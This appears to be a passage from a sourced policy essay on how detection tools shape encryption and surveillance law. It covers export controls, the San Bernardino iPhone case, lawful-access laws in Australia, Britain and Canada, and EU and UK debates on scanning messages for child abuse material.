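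The courts had a narrower influence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that the government could not require a licence to publish a cipher's source code, because source code is speech. A district court and then a federal appeals court agreed with him. Another judge had rejected a similar challenge by Phil Karn, an engineer, in 1996. McConnell said the policy papers his committee sent to senior officials never treated these cases as important. But the 2000 rules included a special provision letting people post freely available source code online if they told the government, and the rule change allowed government lawyers to have Bernstein's case declared moot before it could reach the Supreme Court. The litigation probably helped shape that provision, even if it did little to end the limits on key length.

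### Whether a new tool played any part

The government presented the looser export rules as part of a package, sending Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act on the day it relaxed them. Clinton (1999), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told Congress that the bill would fund a technical centre at the FBI to help police across the country deal with encryption. The funding was $80 million over four years, and Computerworld's *US relaxes encryption controls* linked the new police powers directly to the looser export rules. This is the best evidence for the claim that better detection makes rules narrower. Officials may have felt able to drop a broad export limit because they expected police to gain better ways of reading particular suspects' messages.

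The package looks more like compensation for the police than a technical advance that made the old rule unnecessary. The centre was only a request for money and had not yet given police a new method. Congress never passed the bill, but the export rules changed anyway. McCullagh (1999) reported in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about the threat from encryption that July, which would be odd if her department had just acquired a way around it. Officials also gave other reasons for the changes. In *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), the White House attributed that year's changes to months of talks with industry, police and privacy groups. In *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), it cited growing demand for strong encryption in world markets.

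It is harder to rule out that a secret tool made the export limits unnecessary. Documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 describe a large programme to defeat commercial encryption, partly by planting weaknesses in products and standards. If the NSA already had such methods in 1999, it may no longer have needed the limits. But a British intelligence document from 2010 describes the effort as covering the previous decade, which puts its start at about the time the limits ended. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested in covert access because it had lost the public argument, in which case the change in the rules led to the new tool.

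Key escrow was the only tool that the government openly offered in exchange for looser rules, and it failed, but exports became freer anyway. Glaeser and Shleifer's model can explain this without any change in detection, because it favours having no rule over a ban once enough of the uses are valuable. As banks, shops and ordinary companies moved online, a growing share of encryption protected something worthwhile, while foreign products reduced the harm that a ban on American ones could prevent. For police purposes, the United States moved from a broad restriction to almost none, even though messages remained as unreadable as before.

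### What export-grade encryption left behind

The old limit kept causing harm long after the government lifted it. Browsers and websites protect their connections with a protocol called TLS (formerly SSL), and they agree on a cipher at the start of each connection. In the 1990s American websites had to work with the weakened browsers that companies sold abroad, so developers built an "export-grade" option into both browser and server software. Most engineers stopped using the option after 2000, but much of the software still contained it.

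In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could trick a vulnerable browser into accepting a 512-bit export-grade RSA key. RSA is a public-key system, and its keys must be much longer than those of an ordinary cipher to give the same protection. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit ordinary key with a public key of about 650 bits, so a 512-bit RSA key is weaker than a 64-bit ordinary key. By 2015 an attacker could break such an RSA key in hours and then read passwords and other private data. Kehl and colleagues report that the flaw had existed for more than a decade and affected connections between Android or Apple devices and hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, of websites. In May 2015 researchers described a second attack, Logjam, which used a weakness in TLS itself to force connections to use export-grade keys.

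These figures count exposed websites and don't show how many passwords were stolen. Engineers who left obsolete code in place for fifteen years are also partly to blame. But the code existed only because the rule had required a weaker product for foreign customers in general. A licensing rule that covered only particular foreign governments would not have put a weak option into every browser. The people exposed by that option in 2015 included Americans whose encryption the law had never restricted.

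## Locked phones and encrypted accounts since 2014

In September 2014 Apple announced that it could no longer unlock iPhones running its latest software, even for police with a warrant, because only the owner's passcode would unlock the data. Google announced a similar change for Android phones. In the 1990s governments had argued over whether people could have strong encryption. Now that ordinary customers were getting it by default, officials wanted companies to keep some way of reading the data.

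One way to give police access to encrypted data is to place a general duty on companies to keep data readable, so that they can hand it over under a warrant. The other is "lawful hacking", in which police, also under a warrant, use an existing flaw to break into one suspect's device. Both aim at named suspects, but only the general duty changes the product, and it does so for every customer. Bellovin, Blaze, Clark and Landau recommended the second approach in *Lawful Hacking* (2014), arguing that software will always contain flaws and police may as well use them.

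Lawful hacking also puts bystanders at risk. Police can use a flaw only until the manufacturer fixes it, so they have a reason to keep it secret, which leaves everyone else with the same phone exposed. In 2017, attackers used a hacking tool leaked from the NSA to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

If better detection makes rules narrower, the demand for a general duty should have weakened as police got better at breaking into single devices.

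### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015 a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The next day the FBI seized an iPhone 5c used by one of the attackers, Syed Rizwan Farook. The phone imposed growing delays between passcode guesses and would erase its data after ten wrong ones.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software, for this phone only, that would turn off the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI submit guesses electronically. The order did not require Apple to break the phone's encryption. Each guess takes an iPhone about 80 milliseconds, so without the erase function and delays a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and all million six-digit ones in about 22 hours.

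The government stressed that the order covered one phone and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Apple answered that the same software, with small changes, would work on other phones, and that prosecutors elsewhere would ask for it. The legal principle behind the order was broader than the search of one phone.

No court settled the question. On 21 March, before the judge had ruled on Apple's objections, prosecutors reported that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they said the FBI had opened it and no longer needed Apple's help. The phone held only information about work and nothing about the plot, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

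### How hard the FBI had looked

Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, later worried that staff had known of a way into the phone while the bureau's director, James Comey, was telling Congress there was none. Her concern led to an inquiry by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General (2018), *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements*. It cleared the FBI of giving false testimony, because nobody there could open the phone when Comey spoke, but found that the unit responsible had not pursued every possibility.

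That unit handled digital evidence, mostly for criminal cases. A separate unit hacked devices for national security work, and its chief believed that a long-standing policy kept its classified methods out of criminal cases. He began calling his contractors only after a managers' meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He already knew that one contractor had finished almost 90% of a method for that model of phone and then turned to other projects. He asked that contractor to prioritize the method, and the contractor demonstrated it to FBI leaders on 20 March.

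The head of the evidence unit told investigators that he was frustrated because the case against Apple could not go on, and that he had asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" His unit had asked partners only what they already had, without having them check with contractors. Hess said that the phone was the "poster child" for the FBI's wider complaint about encryption, and she suspected that the unit chief preferred a court victory to a technical solution. Sanchez, a critic of the FBI's position, concluded from the findings in *Slate* that the search had been half-hearted.

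The FBI disputed part of this account, telling the Inspector General that the contractor had developed the method by itself and that there had been no delay. Three FBI managers gave testimony suggesting otherwise. Even if the FBI's version is correct, a solution was nearly finished when prosecutors told a court that they needed Apple's help.

The tool did end this demand, partly for a legal reason. Prosecutors had relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders, so they had to show that Apple's help was necessary. They could no longer show this once another method worked. A legislature can impose a general duty without first showing that a company's help is necessary.

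In December 2019 a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, and Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. In May 2020 the FBI announced that it had opened both without Apple's help. Barr still repeated his call for legislation. FBI director Christopher Wray said the work had taken months and the method was of limited use on other phones.

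### How common the tools became

Officials overstated how many phones they could not open. In early 2018 Wray said that the FBI had failed to get into 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year. That May the *Washington Post* reported that the bureau had counted some devices more than once because it drew on three separate databases. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. That many locked devices is still a real problem for investigators, but the figure Congress had been hearing was about four to eight times too high.

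Meanwhile, the price of opening locked phones fell. Senator Dianne Feinstein said that the FBI had paid $900,000 to open the San Bernardino phone. By 2018 a company called Grayshift was selling police a device for unlocking iPhones for $15,000 to $30,000. *Mass Extraction* (2020), by the research group Upturn, is the best survey of how American police use such tools. It used public records to identify at least 2,000 agencies that had bought phone-extraction tools, including 49 of the 50 largest police departments. Forty-four of those agencies alone carried out about 50,000 extractions between 2015 and 2019.

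These figures measure ownership and use of the tools, not how often they work on locked phones. Many extractions involve phones whose owners have unlocked them or given police the passcode. Phone manufacturers also try to block the tools. In 2018 Apple began blocking data connections through an iPhone's charging port once the phone had been locked for an hour, which made some tools less useful until toolmakers found a workaround.

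Police also need the phone itself to use an extraction tool. To read messages as a suspect sends them, they have to hack the phone remotely, which is much rarer. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) calls the software for this an "on-device investigative tool". According to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022), the RCMP uses it only in extreme cases and with a judge's permission. *Lawful Access Challenges*, part of a 2025 report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), whose members have access to secret material, reports that the RCMP used these tools in 32 investigations, against 49 devices, between 2017 and 2022. In 2023 the RCMP made eight attempts, and two worked.

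| Method | Needs the phone? | What police can read | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction tool | Yes | Data stored on the phone | Newer models and software updates |
| Remote hacking | No | Stored data and new messages | Finding a usable flaw, at high cost |
| Warrant served on a cloud company | No | Whatever the customer has backed up | The company may not hold the key |

The same committee, NSICOP, concluded in its *Assessment* that Canada's police and its intelligence service were not "going dark", the phrase officials often use for losing access to evidence. They still had other sources, such as records of who contacted whom. The committee preferred the term "investigative friction", meaning investigations had become slower, riskier and more expensive. It also accepted that hacking is costly and does not always work.

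### Whether access for one weakens everyone

The main technical objection to a general duty comes from *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and twelve other security researchers. Several of them, including Blaze, Diffie and Rivest, had written the 1997 paper against key recovery, and the 2015 paper argues that the problem has got worse since then.

Modern messaging systems create a fresh key for each short exchange and then delete it, so someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last year's messages. A system that guarantees police access has to keep a lasting way to recover messages, which gives up that protection. The 1997 warnings about complexity and stolen keys still applied. The researchers also asked which governments would qualify for access, since a company that builds it for Britain will find it harder to refuse China.

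One precedent was in 2004 and 2005, when unknown intruders turned on the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. A larger case emerged after the paper, in 2024, when US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

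The paper could not estimate how likely such a breach would be, because no government had proposed a specific design. The strongest official reply came from Levy and Robinson, two senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, who offered a design in a 2018 essay for the website Lawfare. A messaging company already controls who belongs to a group chat. With a warrant, it could silently add the police to a suspect's chat without weakening the cipher. Levy and Robinson also expected that the details of any such scheme would become public and that criminals would not simply switch services, as Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

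A second part of the reply is that companies already accept comparable risks for their own convenience. Apple holds a signing key for its software updates, and a thief who could use it might compromise any iPhone. By default, Apple also keeps the keys to most customers' online backups so it can help people who forget their passwords.

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of others signed a reply to Levy and Robinson in 2019. To hide the extra participant, a company would have to build its app so that it could show users a false list of participants. Since everyone runs the same app, no user could rely on the list any more. The comparison with update keys is also imperfect, because a few employees use those keys under tight control, while police forces in many countries would send access requests every day.

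The objection is therefore strongest against central stores of keys and weaker against Levy and Robinson's design. The dispute over their design is about how much a changed app would endanger people the police never target, and neither side has measured that danger.

### Australia's 2018 law

Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act in December 2018, when phone-extraction tools were already in wide use. The Act lets agencies ask companies for voluntary help, order them to use abilities they already have, or, through a "technical capability notice", order them to build new ones. It also gave police a new warrant for hacking into computers. Parliament adopted both lawful hacking and duties on companies, whereas if better detection made rules narrower, we would expect one to replace the other.

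The Act forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness", which it defines as a weakness affecting a whole class of technology. It exempts a weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person. This exemption fits a method like the silent participant. Critics object that it assumes the weakness can be limited to that person's technology, when a company may have to change a product for everyone before it can use the change against one person.

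The law remains in force. The government's early annual reports recorded dozens of police requests for voluntary help and no technical capability notices, but those reports do not cover ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. In April 2024 ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, was still publicly urging companies to give his officers access to encrypted chats. The lack of notices in the reports does not prove that the power is useless, because companies may comply with requests knowing that an order could follow.

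### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain also has both powers in one statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which allows hacking warrants and technical capability notices. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice about Advanced Data Protection. This optional setting applies end-to-end encryption to backups and other data in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so that only the customer's own devices can decrypt the data. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered users worldwide and required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable", so that officials with a warrant could read the data.

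Apple withdrew the setting from Britain the next month. Its notice to customers listed ten kinds of data that British users can no longer protect with end-to-end encryption, including device backups, photos and notes. Fifteen other kinds, such as health data and saved passwords, keep end-to-end encryption, as do iMessage and FaceTime. But an ordinary iCloud backup can include the key to a customer's stored messages, which weakens their protection.

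The British authorities still need a warrant to read anyone's backup, so the search is targeted. But the restriction is a blanket one, because no British customer can turn the setting on, whether or not the police have any interest in them.

After American officials objected, the Home Office issued a new notice, reportedly limited to British users. In October 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own claim before the tribunal, reported in August 2026 that Apple had brought a second challenge. The demand narrowed from users worldwide to those in Britain after pressure from an ally, not because detection had improved.

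On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Anyone interested could already have read about the notice, so the tribunal rejected the argument that confirming it would harm national security. Martin reports that the judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful and are due to consider that in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still cannot turn the setting on. Those who already had it will eventually have to switch it off to keep their accounts, but as of 21 November the community news site anoni.net had found no deadline (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

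After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". For most of iCloud's history, investigators could get a suspect's backup from Apple without finding the phone or hacking anything. Phone-extraction tools do not replace that source when the phone is missing, destroyed or abroad.

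### Canada's Bill C-22

Canada is the latest country to consider a general duty, in Bill C-22, which the government introduced on 12 March 2026. In *Canada introduces new tools for law enforcement to investigate threats* (2026), the Government of Canada said that the bill would bring the country into line with its main intelligence allies, which all have lawful access regimes. Part 2 would let the cabinet, by regulation, and the public safety minister, by order, require digital services to build technical capabilities for investigators. The minister's orders would need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official. In *(Un)forced Errors*, an analysis for the Citizen Lab and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026) object that the government could impose any obligation on any provider.

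In June, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security amended *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026). Under one amendment, no company would have to decrypt a customer's data unless it had supplied the encryption and had what it needed to decrypt the data. Under another, no company would have to introduce a "systemic vulnerability", but that term would exclude a risk relating only to people already under a warrant or similar authority, an exclusion that resembles the Australian one.

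The minister, Gary Anandasangaree, described the result in September as a compromise. He said breaking encryption was "off limits" except for a "minor opening" in "extenuating circumstances". Geist (2026) found in *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* that neither side accepted this. Geist is a law professor and a persistent critic of the bill, but he quotes the police and the companies directly.

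The police object that the bill gives them little they cannot already get. A company offering end-to-end encryption does not hold its customers' keys, so the decryption clause exempts the services that frustrate investigators most. Thomas Carrique, who heads Ontario's provincial police, called encryption "a significant sticking point". In May an RCMP official had told the House committee that police wanted the bill because it could give them access to encrypted communications (Geist, *RCMP Confirms Bill C-22 Concerns*, 2026).

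Nearly two dozen companies and industry groups object that the clause protects them too little. It covers decryption but does not clearly stop the government from ordering another form of access, such as secretly adding a participant to a conversation. Signal, a messaging service, has told both houses of Parliament that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its encryption.

Compromise is difficult because a company either can read a message or cannot. A law can limit how often police use that capability and require a judge's approval each time, but the company still has to build it. The minister's opening may be minor in the number of people searched, but its effect on the product might not be.

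Senator Yuen Pau Woo tried to close the gap on 3 December with an amendment to bar orders under Part 2 that made companies decrypt data or weaken any electronic protection, including end-to-end encryption. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13, with seven abstentions. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that Senator Tony Dean argued both that the amendment would erode powers the police needed and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. If the second argument were right, the amendment would not have taken any powers from the police.

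Another senator, Pierre Dalphond, noted that the decryption clause follows a 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, and asked why Canada should demand less of technology companies. But Geist points out that the American law applies to telephone and network companies and excludes messaging services. Canada would apply its wording to companies that the US Congress left out.

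The Senate passed the bill the same day by 58 votes to 6. Because senators had amended it, it has gone back to the House of Commons and is not yet law.

### Whether a better tool would end the demand

There is good evidence that gaps in the tools explain much of the demand for access. An expensive method succeeded in only two of eight attempts, although that is a very small sample, and the Pensacola phones took months to open. Demands have also shifted, seemingly toward access that the tools could not provide. In 2016 the FBI wanted help with a phone in its possession, which is the job extraction tools do best. The British notice concerns online backups and the Canadian dispute concerns messages, both of which police may want without having the phone.

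Some of the demand does not depend on those gaps. The head of the FBI's evidence unit regretted that a tool had worked because its success deprived him of a precedent. Barr wanted legislation even after the FBI had opened the phones that prompted his complaint. The British government says that elected governments and judges should make decisions about public safety, and that these decisions should not be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". This argument about authority would apply even if police could open every phone. Canada would also still want to match its allies if police had a better tool.

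Nobody has tested a cheap, fast tool that can reach any device remotely, and such a tool might not ease the dispute. Companies would rush to fix the flaws it exploited, so police would still want a permanent way in. Citizens would also have reason to fear a government that could enter any phone at will, even if it promised to enter only a few.

Canada may provide a smaller test. A Senate committee amended a bill to require that the cabinet and the minister be satisfied that each obligation they impose is "necessary and proportionate". The committee passed the amendment ten to two over the objections of the bill's sponsor and the police, as Geist reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026). The government opposes the amendment, but if the House keeps it, a company facing an order could argue that police already have another way to get the data. That argument ended the San Bernardino case,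 and better police tools would make it stronger under this wording.

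## Scanning private messages for child abuse images

Police who break into a phone usually have a suspect already, whereas message scanning software checks everybody's messages to find suspects. Scanning is therefore a blanket search, even if the rule it enforces is narrow.

Hardly anyone disputes that child abuse material is harmful, and the tools for finding it range from very precise to rather imprecise. If precision determines what lawmakers permit, we would expect them to permit only the precise tools.

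### Known images, new images and grooming

The simplest task is to find copies of pictures already confirmed as illegal. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, shrinks a picture, converts it to shades of grey, lays a grid over it and records how the brightness changes in each cell. The resulting numbers, called a perceptual hash or fingerprint, barely change if someone resizes or compresses the picture. The software compares this fingerprint with a list from child protection organisations and reports a match when two are close enough. A looser cut-off finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

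New images are not on any list, so companies use classifiers, programs that learn from examples to estimate how likely a picture is to be illegal. That estimate has to account for age and context. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the picture. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, the *New York Times* reported in 2022.

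Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is even harder to detect. A question about school or a request to keep a secret may be harmless, and the crime depends on the ages and intentions of the people involved, which software cannot directly observe. Tools therefore score whole conversations for suspicious patterns.

When the European Commission proposed a scanning law in 2022, its impact assessment collected figures that came largely from the tools' makers. (Thorn is an American charity that sells detection software.)

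| Task | Tool | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | PhotoDNA | At most 1 false match in 50 billion |
| New images | Thorn's classifier | 99.9% of flagged images are illegal, when set to find 80% of the illegal images in the test |
| Grooming | Microsoft's text tool | 88% of flagged conversations still look criminal after human review |

These figures are not directly comparable because PhotoDNA's is a false positive rate, while the other two describe precision, the share of flagged items that are illegal. Precision depends on both the tool and how common illegal material is in what it searches. Microsoft's figure also doesn't measure sensitivity, the share of groomers the tool detects.

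### False alarms at scale

Suppose a service carries a billion messages and one in a million is illegal, or 1,000 in total. A tool that wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful messages would flag about a million of them, along with at most 1,000 illegal ones. About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false.

| False positive rate | Lawful messages flagged | Illegal messages flagged, at most | Precision, at best |
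|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.02 | 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

The same arithmetic applies to Thorn's figure. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 illegal and 1,000 lawful images, a classifier that finds 800 of the illegal ones with 99.9% precision would wrongly flag 0.8 lawful images on average, a false positive rate of 0.08%. In the billion messages above, the same classifier would find 800 illegal ones and wrongly flag about 800,000 lawful ones, so its precision would be only about 0.1%.

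Scanning only suspects' messages can raise precision without a better tool. Suppose a court lets the service scan a group of suspects who send a million messages, one in a hundred of them illegal. The tool with the 0.1% false positive rate now flags 990 lawful messages and up to 10,000 illegal ones, so its precision rises to as much as about 91%.

A company can also have employees check flagged messages before it reports anything to the police. That spares innocent users an investigation, but a stranger still sees their private pictures or conversations.

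Police receive the reports that remain after these checks. Platforms send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that forwards them to the country concerned. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 (52%) relevant under German criminal law. According to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed abuse material in 852 (20%) and found that 471 (11%) were false alarms.

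Neither country's figures give the error rate of a particular tool. A report may concern a picture that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany, or may lack the details that police need to identify anyone. The totals also mix the three detection tasks with complaints from users. The figures do show, however, that a system can send police many useless reports even when its most accurate component is almost never wrong.

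Police still depend heavily on these reports. Up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse start with a report from an online service, according to a European Commission statement reproduced in CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*. Police could rely on the reports this much even if many of them wasted investigators' time.

### Apple's plan to match photos on the phone

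A company cannot match images on its servers if end-to-end encryption hides them. The alternative is client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. In August 2021 Apple announced such a system for photos being uploaded to iCloud. The technique could also work for messages, which that system did not cover.

The iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash and compare it with a scrambled list stored on the phone. Apple would include only fingerprints supplied by at least two child protection organisations in different jurisdictions, to keep any one government from adding other pictures. The phone would attach an encrypted record of the result to each photo. Apple could read the records of matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the pictures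 and report any abuse material.

Apple claimed that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. In Apple's test on 100 million innocent photos, NeuralHash produced three false matches, or about one in 33 million. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million when it set the threshold at 30 matches. At that rate, someone who uploads 100,000 photos has a one-in-ten chance of a single false match, and the chance of 30 is vastly smaller than one in a trillion. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent, and someone who takes 30 nearly identical photos might get 30 errors at once.

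It also assumes that nobody is trying to cause errors. Less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash that was already in the iPhone's software. Within hours, another researcher made a meaningless grey image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. Someone who knew the fingerprint of an illegal image could, in principle, send innocent-looking pictures that matched it. Apple replied that the extracted version was not final and that a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers would catch such deliberate matches before an employee saw the pictures.

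*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek et al., 2022) confirmed that attackers could make different pictures produce the same fingerprint, and found that slight edits could change a picture's fingerprint enough to avoid a match. A tool that is very accurate on ordinary users' photos may therefore have low sensitivity against offenders who prepare for it, as the Clipper chip did.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also introduced the encrypted backups that Britain later objected to. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, the company said that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for thieves and could lead to demands for other kinds of surveillance. It did not cite the error rate, and its objections would have applied even to a system that made no errors, though Apple also had more reason than most companies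 to protect its reputation for privacy.

### From compulsory to voluntary scanning in the European Union

The Commission's proposal of May 2022 would have let authorities order messaging and storage companies to search for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming. It also covered end-to-end encrypted content, which companies would have had to scan on users' devices (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The proposal therefore gave the least precise detection tool the same legal backing as the most precise one.

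EU laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In 2023 Parliament accepted compulsory detection orders only if a court issued them and they targeted users already known for such offences, according to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. The governments took two years longer to reach a position. In April 2023 the Council's lawyers warned that orders covering everyone's private messages would seriously limit the right to privacy and that courts might strike them down.

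In November 2025 the Council of the EU settled on a text that left out compulsory detection and made voluntary scanning permanently lawful. A leaked German record, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), describes Denmark, which was chairing the Council, as unhappy with its own proposal but out of options. A diplomat quoted in Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content* likewise said there was "no agreement on a more ambitious version". Denmark did not present the change as a response to weak tools. The Netherlands, by contrast, told the Council that removing compulsory detection was a major step forward.

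EU privacy rules have covered messaging services since December 2020, so companies needed a legal exemption even to scan messages voluntarily. A temporary exemption began in August 2021, and the EU extended it once. In March 2026 Parliament rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

The exemption returned in July even though more members of Parliament voted against it than for it. TechSpot's *The EU just revived a law* reports that 314 voted against, 276 voted for and 17 abstained, but blocking it required an absolute majority of 361. The new version is valid until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The law disappeared and returned within about three months, which voting rules and shifting majorities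 explain better than any change in the software.

### What Parliament and the governments want now

The two sides are still negotiating the permanent law. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes the choice as either letting companies choose to scan all users or requiring them to scan suspects.

Parliament wants searches to be limited to known images, targeted at specific users and approved in advance by a judge. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments want companies to be free to carry out all three detection tasks. Several others would allow searches for known and new images, and some would allow searches only for known images.

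In June the Council's chair, then Cyprus, tried to combine the two approaches. Its note to ambassadors, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2026), offered voluntary searches of private content, which national authorities could suspend, and compulsory orders aimed at specific users. By autumn, the chair still had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a Swedish campaigner's summary of a later Council note, some governments opposed orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that led to indiscriminate scanning. A few might accept safeguards such as search plans and later review, provided these did not delay voluntary scanning.

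Precision explains part of this pattern. The governments' preferences expand in order from known images to new images to grooming, and every group in the cable that wants the less precise tools also wants the more precise one. Parliament's insistence on known images also fits this explanation. Limiting scans to named users, as Parliament demands, would greatly reduce false alarms from a mediocre tool.

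But image matching hardly needs that help, and according to the June note, Parliament was "very critical" of voluntary searches of private content "even for known" material. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. A more precise tool would not resolve her objection, which is to searching people without suspicion. The German Bar Association also wants detection only on concrete suspicion, by a judge's order and for known material.

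The positions of governments that favor broader scanning don't track the tools' precision either. France and Hungary called the detection of grooming a red line, although the tools for it are the weakest. Their position makes more sense if they weigh the harm as well as the errors. A matched image usually records past abuse, whereas a grooming alert may come in time to prevent it. According to the Commission statement, grooming reports rose more than thirtyfold in five years. A government that expects these alerts to save children from abuse may accept many more false alarms than another government would.

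How the law will treat encryption is also unsettled. In the June note, the regulation covers encrypted communications but creates no duty to decrypt them or provide access to them. Leaked documents described the result as a provisional exclusion of end-to-end encrypted content. France presented this to the other governments as a concession to Parliament, which again suggests bargaining. A proposal from Ireland, the Council's current chair, leaked on 1 December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that the proposal would remove the express protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, and so might permit client-side scanning.

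Both sides lobbied before the member states' ambassadors met on 2 December. Breyer, a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of known abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a quick agreement. Negotiators hope to finish at their next meeting, due on 8 December, but Reuter considers an agreement far from certain. If they fail to agree, the temporary exemption continues until 2028.

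Since 2022 the main proposal has narrowed from compulsory scanning of everything, including encrypted messages, to voluntary scanning that probably excludes encrypted messages. At each step, the participants cited votes, legal risks or concessions, and none of them attributed the change to a new tool.

### Britain's accuracy standard

British law comes closer to tying a rule to the quality of a tool. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the online safety regulator, can order a company to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. The technology must first meet accuracy standards set by the government. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that these standards took effect only in September 2026 and that Ofcom had not announced an accredited tool by mid-November.

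If the standard is demanding, Ofcom could order image matching years before it could order grooming detection. But once a technology met the standard, Ofcom could use a power to search private messages that it cannot use today. Better detection would then lead to more regulation, which Glaeser and Shleifer's model can predict when the alternative to a workable rule is no rule.

Ofcom's decisions of 16 November provide some direct evidence that precision matters. Large platforms would have to look for abuse images, including new ones, in content that users share publicly. Ofcom dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for abuse images. The rules still need Parliament's approval and would take effect in February 2027.

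Precision doesn't explain why matching is limited to public content, however, because matching software recognises a known picture equally well in a private message. Under Ofcom's guidance, a platform may judge a whole encrypted group chat by what remains visible: its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with privacy. A description is weaker evidence than the messages themselves, so a platform that acts on it could penalise members who shared nothing illegal.

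Campaigners had asked Ofcom to go further and require scanning on phones. Ofcom replied that the Act gave it no power to regulate devices, though it did not rule out an order under section 121. A better scanner would not give Ofcom authority over devices.

In a separate government effort aimed at devices, Keir Starmer gave technology companies in June 2026 until September to introduce controls that stop children from sending or receiving sexually explicit images. This plan also involves checking pictures on the device, but the software has to recognise nudity, not judge whether a picture is illegal. If the software only blocks pictures, a mistake inconveniences a child but does not report anyone to the police, so a less accurate tool may be good enough. Apple has offered a similar feature since December 2021, when its Messages app began warning children about nude images. Its plan to report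 abuse images was on hold at the time.

Security specialists object to the device plan too. *The UK's on-device scanning plan is a threat to enterprise environments*, a TechRadar article by a writer at a training company, argues that a scanner with deep access to a phone gives attackers a new target and that employers could not monitor what it did with confidential data. Signal and the British Computer Society issued similar warnings.

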